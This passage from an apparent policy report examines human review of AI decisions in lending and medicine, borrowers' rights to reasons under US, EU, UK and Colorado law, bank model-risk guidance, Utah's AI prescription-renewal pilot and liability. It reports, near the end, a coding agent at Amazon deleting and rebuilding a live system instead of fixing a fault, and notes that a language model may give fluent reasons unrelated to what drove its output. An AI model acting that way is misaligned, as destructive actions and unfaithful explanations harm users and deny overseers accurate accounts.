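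Planted test cases address a different problem, which is that people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A loan reviewer whose software is wrong once in a hundred files may have the same difficulty, although reading documents differs from searching pictures.

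A manager can add files with known errors to the queue, along with correct ones, and tell the reviewer the result afterwards. Because the manager knows the right answers, this also measures d and f directly. With 100 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 40 has a true catch rate between about 30% and 50%. The planted files have to look real, and someone must remove them before the system sends a letter. Frequent tests could make reviewers too suspicious, which is why the correct files are needed.

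Auditing a sample of finished decisions can show whether the whole arrangement works, but it protects few of the people affected, since most errors fall outside the sample. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking outcomes after people have made their decisions, as well as testing the software in advance. In their study, a test of the fair models alone would have shown no preference for Germans, but German professionals who used those models still favored Germans.

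With simple random samples, though, an auditor would have to check roughly 11,000 decisions made with review and another 11,000 made without it to reliably tell a 5.85% error rate from a 5% one. Checking the overruled cases instead takes far fewer decisions. When there are only two possible results, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the original example about 41% are right, and an auditor who checked 250 overrides would have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the reviewer was creating more errors than they corrected.

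The auditor still needs a way to establish the right answer. This is fairly easy when the dispute is about whether a rent payment recurs every month. It is much harder to establish whether a refused borrower would have repaid, because there was no loan to repay. Agreement among several independent experts may be the best available substitute for a repayment record.

The remaining option is to send people only the uncertain cases, as German banks do with yellow applications. Züger and colleagues recommend this for other fields where decisions are complex. They describe how it works but don't compare it with reviewing everything, so the best argument for it is arithmetic. Suppose the software flags 200 of 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. The same reviewer would correct 12 errors and create about 5, for a final error rate of 4.3%, compared with 5.85% when reviewing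 all 1,000. The reviewer would also have five times as long for each file, which could raise d.

This depends entirely on the software flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it flagged 200 cases at random, they would include only about 10 errors, and the final error rate would be 5.2%, slightly worse than with no review. With this reviewer, the flagged fifth must contain at least 28% of all the errors for review to help. Gemini's overconfidence in the bank-statement tests suggests that a lender should check its own system's flags before relying on them.

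In this example, even good flags would leave 20 confident errors that no reviewer sees. The man with the severance payment might be among them, because software that records him as having no income can refuse him with high confidence. A lender that reviews only uncertain cases should also audit a random sample of the confident refusals, and give applicants space on the form to explain what the other fields leave out.

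## The right to reasons, correction and human review

An applicant can sometimes spot a mistake that the lender's software and staff have missed. The woman whose lender counted a one-time $400 payment toward her sister's rent as a monthly debt would recognise the error immediately if she saw the figure. Where she lives determines whether she can see the figure, correct it and get a person to reconsider the decision.

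### A refusal notice in the United States

A US lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the adverse action notice doesn't give the specific reasons, Regulation B lets the applicant ask for them within 60 days. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

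Her notice would probably give the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. This accurately describes the lender's calculation, but the calculation includes a $400 monthly debt she doesn't owe. The lender doesn't have to disclose that debt or the $750 monthly total it counted. She knows she owes only $350 a month on her car, so she may suspect a mistake, but federal law gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

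She has stronger rights against a credit agency. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it. She then has 60 days to request a free copy, and she can dispute anything inaccurate, which the agency must usually investigate within 30 days. None of this would help her, because the false debt came from the lender's reading of her bank statement and isn't in the agency's file.

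### Choosing the principal reasons

The lender also has to identify the principal reasons. With a points-based scorecard, it can compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, this can be the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In an invented example, the pass mark is 180 and the applicant scored 165.

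| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 60 | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 55 | 25 | 38 | 8 |
| Payment record | 90 | 85 | None | 79 | None |
| Total | 165 | 200 | | 182 | |

Under the first method, the main reason is her short credit history, while under the second it is her debt. The reasons differ because many applicants who barely pass here are young borrowers with short histories and few debts. The commentary allows either reason, but they would lead the applicant to do different things. She can only wait for her credit history to lengthen, but she could pay off enough debt to gain 20 points, which would raise her score to 185 and get her the loan.

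With three factors, the lender could list both reasons, and the choice of method would change only their order. The choice matters more when a model has hundreds of features. According to the commentary, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so the method can determine which reasons she is given.

Boosted trees don't assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one depends on the others. A common solution is Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the factors that produced it. Suppose a model predicts a 6% risk of default for a typical approved applicant. High debt alone would raise this to 10%, a recent missed payment alone to 8%, and the two together to 20%.

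The calculation adds the two problems in each possible order and averages the increase from each. Debt adds 4 percentage points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, an average of 8. The missed payment adds 2 or 10 in the same two positions, an average of 6. The two averages add up to the full rise from 6% to 20%, and debt is the main reason for it.

This result also depends on the comparison, since a lender that started from the average applicant might get a different order. The two averages do not show what would have changed the decision. At the 11.8% cut-off used earlier, the applicant would have got the loan with either problem alone.

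If a language model judges the whole file, the lender will find it harder to explain a refusal. The model will generate a fluent reason when prompted, but that reason may not be what determined its output. The lender could test it by removing the stated problem from the file and running the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

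The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once told lenders, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they must give specific reasons for refusals based on complex algorithms, even when the model makes those reasons difficult to identify. In a second circular in September 2023, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), the Bureau said lenders could not rely on the sample form's checklist of reasons when those reasons didn't accurately or specifically explain the refusal.

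The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the Bureau's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the Bureau's circulars only interpreted. CDIA, the trade body for US credit agencies, quotes a passage of the commentary that requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. A lender that refuses someone because of an unusual piece of data therefore can't substitute a more familiar reason from the checklist. Applicants can still sue under the Act, but they have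 lost a clear statement from the regulator that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons.

### European rights after an automated refusal

The GDPR offers a refused borrower more, but its strongest protections apply only to fully automated decisions. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that Article 22 is worded as an individual right but works as a general ban on such decisions when they have significant effects. A lender that relies on the exceptions for contracts or explicit consent must let the applicant express their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

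A lender might try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve every result. European data protection regulators don't accept this unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the result and also considers other information. An applicant can't easily tell whether the employee met these conditions. Levitina warns that a lender may treat the employee's involvement as a reason not to tell applicants about the software, which makes a breach very hard to detect.

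The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 closed another loophole in the ban. A credit score can itself count as the decision, so the credit agency must also qualify for one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice expressed serious doubts about whether German scoring law provided a valid exception, but left that question to the German court.

Whether the ruling applies still depends on how the lender uses the score. At the bank with the traffic-light system, a red result would probably count as an automated decision, but a yellow one wouldn't if the analyst really reassessed the file. Two applicants with similar scores could therefore have different rights without knowing which colour they had been given.

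In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of 27 February 2025, the court explained what explanation a borrower can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

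An explanation like that would have been much more useful to the mortgage applicant than a phrase about excessive obligations. With her income and a 43% limit, she could have had up to $695 a month in other debts, and the lender had counted $750. If she had seen the $750 figure, she would have known it was wrong. The GDPR also gives people a right to see their data and have errors corrected, whether or not software made the decision.

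Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person should see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This lets an independent body check the company's claim, but few people will pursue a legal dispute over a €10 phone contract.

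### New credit rights in the EU, and the UK's different approach

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers rights whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This removes much of the argument about whether software decided alone. A lender that refuses an applicant must tell them about the automated processing, their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

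The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can describe their circumstances to the lender and have it review both the assessment and the decision. The German applicant whose severance payment the rating system could not take into account could explain the payment to the lender, even if an employee had formally refused his application.

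The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, so home buyers still depend on the GDPR and an older directive with weaker rights. Member states must put the new rights into national law, and if they do so late or carelessly, borrowers could have less protection than the directive requires.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help home buyers more. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a significant decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers credit scoring of individuals, and a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so borrowers covered by the new directive may seldom need it.

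It is uncertain when people will be able to use Article 86, because it depends on the act's category of high-risk systems, and the main rules for that category don't yet apply to credit scoring. If logistic regression turns out not to count as AI, many traditional scorecards will be outside Article 86.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, has dropped the general ban it inherited from the GDPR. Since February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed companies to make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

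The change affects refused borrowers less than it sounds, because EU lenders could already use the contract exception for many automated loan decisions, and the safeguards afterwards are similar. The new directive now creates a larger difference between the UK and the EU. It lets an EU applicant for a consumer loan demand an explanation and a review even if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, whereas a British applicant can't rely on the UK safeguards in that case.

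### Colorado's act and its new rules

Colorado gives borrowers rights that US federal law doesn't. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaced a broader 2024 law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose output affects the outcome of a decision about matters such as credit, housing or employment, and is more than a minor factor in that decision.

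If the mortgage applicant lived in Colorado, the lender would have to give notice that it used such software, for instance through a prominent link on its website. Within 30 days of refusing her, it would have to describe the software's role in plain language and tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. The lender can use a federal refusal notice for this if the notice includes everything Colorado requires. She could ask for corrections and a human review, but Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that she couldn't opt out of the software.

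The right to review suits her case well because the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, including her bank statement, which shows the payment to her sister only once. The reviewer must also have training and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply default to the software's output.

Her right to a correction is less certain, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She did make the $400 payment, and the lender might argue that calling it monthly was the software's opinion. That argument is weak, because whether she pays every month is a question of fact. The lender could also claim that the act doesn't cover its agent because it only summarised her file for an underwriter. The act does exempt tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, but an agent that classifies a payment as a recurring debt does more than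 that.

The lender must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that clarify this phrase. According to National Law Review (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to review a case must support its decision with specific evidence.

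If a review costs a lender $40 and one review in ten changes the decision, the lender spends $400 per changed decision. That is little compared with losing a house, but a lender might reasonably object to spending it on a store card with a $300 limit. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so a borrower may be able to request a review when software influences a refusal to change a repayment plan.

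An earlier draft of the rules, published in August, was stricter in two ways. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that a company unable to explain the principal reasons accurately would have been in breach. The human reviewer also couldn't have used automated decision-making technology to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The department revised its proposals in October after more than 60 comments (Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, 2026), so the August draft shows only its early aims, not lenders' final duties.

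Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, and the act gives consumers no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature allotted $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little capacity, the attorney general will probably have to focus on widespread violations.

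A federal court order also limits enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court blocked enforcement of the original Colorado law on 27 April, after the AI company xAI challenged it. The case continues against the replacement act. *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (Moore & Van Allen, 2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to seek an injunction. The attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The rights may therefore take effect on 1 January before anyone can enforce them.

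### Patients who can't contest a decision

These rights depend on someone receiving a notice, understanding it and complaining. An unconscious patient can't do any of this, and the deadlines are too long for intensive care. Colorado allows 30 days for an explanation, and an organisation covered by the GDPR usually has a month to answer a request for data. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often have to decide about life support within days.

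Much of medicine is also outside these laws. The Colorado General Assembly exempted medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration and most of the healthcare providers and health insurers that federal privacy law covers. Patients get a general notice about the use of advanced technology, and fuller disclosures only if software helps decide whether they qualify for financial assistance. Article 86 of the AI Act covers certain listed uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage, but the list doesn't include software that predicts what an unconscious patient would choose.

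The reasoning in the SCHUFA case might bring a patient preference predictor under Article 22, though no court has tested this argument. If doctors and families nearly always followed the predictor's output, a court could treat the prediction as the decision. Because the predictor would use health data, the hospital would then need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The retired teacher could have consented while he was well, but not after his stroke.

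His daughter is the obvious person to act for him. For access to health records, US federal privacy rules generally treat someone with legal authority over a patient's medical decisions as the patient. She could therefore ask to see the relevant records and request corrections. In the EU, national law determines who may act for an adult without capacity. Colorado's act mentions parents and guardians only in its provisions on education.

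She might do more good by adding evidence than by contesting the model's calculations. If the predictor relied on her father's 2016 email about his brother, the email would be accurate but incomplete without the 2023 message in which he changed his mind. The GDPR gives people the right to have incomplete personal data completed. To use that right, she would need to know which documents the predictor had relied on, and a list of the features that raised or lowered the probability wouldn't show her.

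A surrogate may also contest a correct prediction because it conflicts with their own wishes. A hospital ethics committee could judge the dispute on the evidence of what the patient wanted, without assuming that either the surrogate or the model is right.

In England and Wales, when a patient lacks capacity and has no suitable family or friends to consult, the health service must normally appoint an independent advocate before providing, withholding or stopping serious treatment. Emergencies are an exception. An advocate could question a prediction as a relative could, though without knowing the patient.

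A relative or advocate needs the right to challenge a prediction before the decision is made. The hospital could show them the evidence first and continue treatment while they check it, unless waiting would cause serious harm. An explanation after the patient's death might help the family or improve the system, but the GDPR doesn't cover the data of people who have died.

Patients whom a mortality model fails to flag may be awake and able to complain, but nobody has refused them anything and they receive no notice. A right to reasons wouldn't help them, because they wouldn't know there was anything to ask about. Hospitals could instead tell all patients that they can request a conversation about their care, whatever their score.

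## Approval, supervision and liability

Complaints about individual decisions won't reveal every error, so someone has to examine the system itself, ideally before anyone uses it. If an error still harms someone, the law determines who pays.

### Model risk management in banks

Banks call the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model "model risk". The main US advice on controlling it is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026.

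A bank following this guidance keeps an inventory of its models, with enough detail to understand the risks of each. Before using a credit-scoring model, the bank normally has it validated by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. These validators examine the data and assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes. If the model predicted a 5% risk of default for each of 2,000 borrowers, about 100 should default. If 140 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, though a recession that hit them all at once could be the cause. The bank keeps comparing predictions with outcomes after launch, because its customers and the economy change.

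These checks protect the bank better than they protect applicants. Validators can compare predictions with outcomes only for people who got a loan. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial consequences, so validators have no reason to count what a wrongly refused applicant loses.

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. It is looser than SR 11-7, dropping the call for banks to review their models at least once a year and setting no other interval. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They act only if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

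### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered, so the guidance applies to a bank's boosted-tree credit score but not to a language-model agent that reads bank statements to supply the score's inputs. In the earlier mortgage example, validators could have approved a scoring model that worked perfectly without ever examining the agent that treated a $400 gift as a monthly debt. A careful bank might still find the problem, because the guidance addresses the quality of a model's inputs.

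The footnote tells banks to use their own risk management for excluded systems. The regulators also said they would ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. Separate rules could be justified, since validation methods designed for numerical predictions don't transfer easily to an agent that chooses its own steps. But banks are already using agents, and the federal regulators excluded agents from the guidance without offering a substitute.

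State supervisors have partly filled the gap. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework for examining how banks and other lenders use AI. According to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*, the framework gives examiners opening questions, a list of documents to request and procedures for checking AI inventories and governance. An optional worksheet helps them decide which uses need a closer look. The framework also has supplements on vendors, model risk and consumer protection for nonbank lenders, which include many US mortgage lenders.

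Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) says the framework gives extra scrutiny to AI agents and third-party AI. But it creates no new legal duties, and each state decides how much of it to use. In 2027, Alabama's examiners will start asking banks about their AI, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*.

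US regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers says that a bank that buys software must meet the same legal requirements as if it did the work itself. The regulators have proposed replacing that guidance, but under SR 26-2 supervisors also expect banks to validate and monitor vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. A small lender may have little power to make a large vendor answer its questions, but it can test the product on its own past applications or refuse to buy it.

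### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets binding requirements for certain high-risk systems. These include software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection, and software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Medical software usually qualifies under a separate rule, which covers medical devices that an outside body must certify.

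The main duties for the listed uses were to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| System | High-risk? | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for healthcare | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
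| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| A private insurer's decision whether to pay for a treatment | Not on the list | – |
| Patient preference predictor | Only if it counts as such a device | 2 August 2028 |

The insurance entry covers the price of a policy but not a later refusal to pay for treatment, so a private insurer could probably use a program like nH Predict in Europe without these duties.

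The Act also exempts software on the list if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An agent that copies figures from payslips might qualify. The exemption never applies to profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone), so an agent that judges an applicant's spending habits would remain high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make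 or assist decisions about them.

Article 27 requires lenders, life and health insurers and providers of public services to assess a listed system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify who could be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must report the results to the authority that supervises the market. A hospital using a certified device doesn't need to do this assessment unless that use is also listed.

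A bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still have reviewers who make its decisions worse. The articles require reviewers to be competent and able to overrule the software, but don't require the bank to measure whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. That measurement would fit naturally under Article 27, if supervisors asked for it.

### When medical software is a device

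In the United States, software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must use the kind of medical information clinicians normally discuss, and make recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to check the basis of each recommendation without relying primarily on the software.

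The last condition is the hardest for machine learning to meet. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind its advice may qualify for the exemption, but one that only names patients likely to die probably doesn't, because the doctor can't see the basis for the prediction. Urgency also counts against an exemption, since a doctor with two minutes to act can't check the reasoning.

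The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It previously expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense medically, but a doctor may find a single recommendation harder to reject.

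Other software may avoid FDA review because it has no medical purpose in the legal sense. Much administrative software is exempt, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits, so the FDA is unlikely to check the software an insurer uses to decide coverage. A patient preference predictor estimates which treatment a patient would choose and doesn't diagnose disease, so its developers could argue that it isn't a medical device. It might then influence whether a patient lives, even though no regulator has tested its accuracy.

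European law is broader in that its definition of a medical device expressly includes software for prediction and prognosis. A mortality model that informs treatment would probably need outside certification. As in the United States, it is unclear whether a preference predictor would need it.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried another approach, in which the state suspends some of its rules for one company and reduces human review in stages. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Patients confirm that they are in Utah and answer questions about their health. The system checks their prescription history, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

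The system can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The original list had 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and left out injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of doctor review for prescriptions renewed by Doctronic's AI. In Phase One, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are consistently safe, Phase Two moves the review to shortly after the AI issues the prescription. In Phase Three, doctors check only a random sample. Early reports that the AI was already renewing prescriptions without doctors were therefore wrong, or at least premature.

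Becker's reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. That is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If one renewal in 500 caused serious harm, the doctors would have a 61% chance of seeing no such case in the first 250.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's five-month results. The figures below convert the percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

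| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The 65 disagreements in the first row matter most for safety. In those cases the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. Most of these patients might have been fine without it, but in Phase Three they would get the drug before any doctor reviewed their case, and doctors would review only a sample of cases. The 87 unnecessary referrals take up doctors' time and delay some renewals, though the state reasonably prefers this kind of error in a new system.

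TechTarget doesn't report the number of cases, so the margin of error is unknown. The doctors also worked from information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about dizziness, for instance, a doctor reading its summary might approve the renewal without noticing the omission. A better test would have a second doctor interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's record. It should also measure how often two doctors disagree about ordinary renewals, because 91% agreement could be better or worse than normal practice.

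About three months after launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found ways someone might deliberately manipulate the system, but the state judged harm to typical users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

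In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, but it later removed two drugs from the list. A critic in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can take a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the system can't.

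Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without the same scrutiny. The state's programme has grown quickly. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, and for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% each month. This new product has its own agreement, and the medical board chose the doctor who oversees its reviews, so the state had apparently learned from the earlier complaint. Acne creams also carry much less risk than most drugs.

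A state can suspend only its own laws. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The exemption for decision support is unlikely to cover a system that deals directly with patients, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and a future administration could change that.

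### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI system. Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the policy is meant to hold the AI to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. The insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient would be paid. But it doesn't determine the standard a court would apply to the software, and the company hasn't shown that a patient could win without proving that someone was careless.

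The published contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), leaves patients' legal claims against the company intact. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state offices that approved the pilot. Mello considers the contract unclear about what the company owes if the AI's errors injure patients. She has a point, since preserving a patient's right to sue doesn't settle which legal standard applies to a prescription that no doctor wrote.

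When a hospital's AI agent makes a mistake that harms a patient, the doctor, the hospital and the vendor could all face claims. Suppose an agent leaves a blood thinner off a patient's discharge list, a doctor signs the list, and the patient has a stroke. The doctor may be liable if a reasonably careful colleague would have noticed the omission. The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also have been careless in choosing or monitoring the agent. The vendor may be liable for a defective product, but US courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The hospital may be able to recover its costs from the vendor, depending on their contract.

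The EU has made claims against vendors easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury and damaged property but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan.

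A borrower's claim is usually against the lender, which must obey lending law whoever built the software. But this doesn't guarantee compensation. The mortgage applicant whose lender misread the payment to her sister may have no claim in the US, because the notice she got truthfully stated the lender's reason, nobody discriminated against her, and US courts are often reluctant to find that a lender owes applicants a general duty of care. In the EU, she might seek compensation under the GDPR for harm caused by inaccurate data.

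### Does autonomous software leave nobody accountable?

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that agents create a gap in accountability for three reasons: no single person controls everything that leads to the harm, agents act too fast for anyone to intervene, and existing law assumes a sequence of human decisions. It describes an outage at Amazon in December 2025, when a coding agent deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of fixing a fault, interrupting service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

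The reply to concerns about a liability gap is that the organisation using the software is already liable for what it does. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. According to Medsker and Virmani, the airline claimed it wasn't liable because the chatbot was legally separate from the company. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812. Better Markets, a US advocacy group that also worries about a gap, cites law professor Deborah DeMott's view that an AI system can't legally be an agent, which leaves it as a tool of the company. Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

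The reply is mostly right about organisations. Amazon's engineer may have taken unfair blame within the company, but customers still knew which company had provided the service. Better Markets goes too far in predicting that courts will hold companies to something close to strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Moffatt won because the tribunal found Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of its information. The UnitedHealth lawsuit, which Better Markets also cites, hasn't reached a verdict.

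Medsker and Virmani are more convincing about the people inside organisations. They use the researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Nolla's chief executive has said that every prescription in Utah's acne pilot carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. If something goes wrong with an unchecked prescription, the named clinician may face questions about a decision they never saw. A contract should make the company responsible for those prescriptions and protect the clinician.

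Some cases remain hard even when everyone agrees that the hospital or lender is responsible for its software's faults. Suppose 30 of 100 similar patients were expected to die, but a fault in a hospital's software raises the number to 40. The fault caused ten deaths, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 40 families can show only a 25% chance that the fault caused their relative's death, and a court normally requires more than 50%. All 40 could lose, although some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival. A regulator who looks at the whole group can see the harm and order the hospital to stop using the software.

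Liability can be hard to assign when an error involves several companies' systems. A lender's agent may use one company's language model, another's document reader and a credit agency's data. The applicant can complain to the lender, but the lender may not be able to show which supplier caused the error, and a small supplier may be unable to pay. Insurance may not cover the loss, since standard policies leave significant gaps for generative AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Courts can hold several companies jointly liable, which protects the victim but can leave the richest company paying for another's mistake.

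Liability is hardest to prove when the system is a patient preference predictor. If doctors stop treatment because of a wrong prediction, the hospital is easy to identify, but the family would have to show that the patient would have chosen to continue, and the only person who could confirm that has died. A court could still ask whether the hospital had tested the predictor, shown the family its evidence and allowed time for objections, so a hospital's duties should cover those steps as well as the outcome.
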